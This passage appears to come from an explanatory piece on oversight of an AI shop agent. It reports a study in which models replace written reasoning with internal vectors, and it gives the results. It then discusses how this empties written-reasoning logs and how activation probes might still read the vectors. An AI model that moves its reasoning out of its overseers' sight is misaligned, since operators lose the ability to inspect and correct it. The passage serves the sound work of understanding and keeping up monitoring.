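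Probes may also become more important if agents write less of their reasoning down. Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, trained small models to replace written reasoning on routine turns with a few vectors that the model feeds back into itself. At each turn, the model chooses between writing its reasoning as text and computing four such vectors,

z(i) = f(h(i−1)), for i = 1 to 4

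where h(i−1) is the network's activation vector at the previous position and f is a small added network. The vectors don't correspond to words. Jung and colleagues trained the model to produce the same action as a version that had reasoned in text, without specifying what the vectors should represent. They then rewarded it for using the vectors when it completed the task correctly.

On search tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters used vectors instead of text on 59 to 91 per cent of turns, depending on the benchmark. It generated 43.6 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 42.7 to 41.7 per cent. On tool-use tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters generated 84.6 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 86.1 to 89.2 per cent. These tests were short, with at most six turns per search, so it is unknown whether the method would work for an agent that runs a shop for months.

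If it did, placing the usual evening order would be a likely candidate for reasoning without text. The written-reasoning column in the table above would then be empty even on evenings when the code calls the model. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the agent harder to interpret. They recommend that operators monitor its actions and outputs, and keep written reasoning or extra logs where the stakes are high.

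The vectors are activations, so a probe can read them, although Jung and colleagues did not try this. The training does not require the vectors to represent the count or the limits in a simple form. A probe trained on a model that reasons in text might also fail on them, so an experimenter would probably have to train a new one. An operator with the weights and the exact context of each call can recompute the vectors, apart from small numerical differences.
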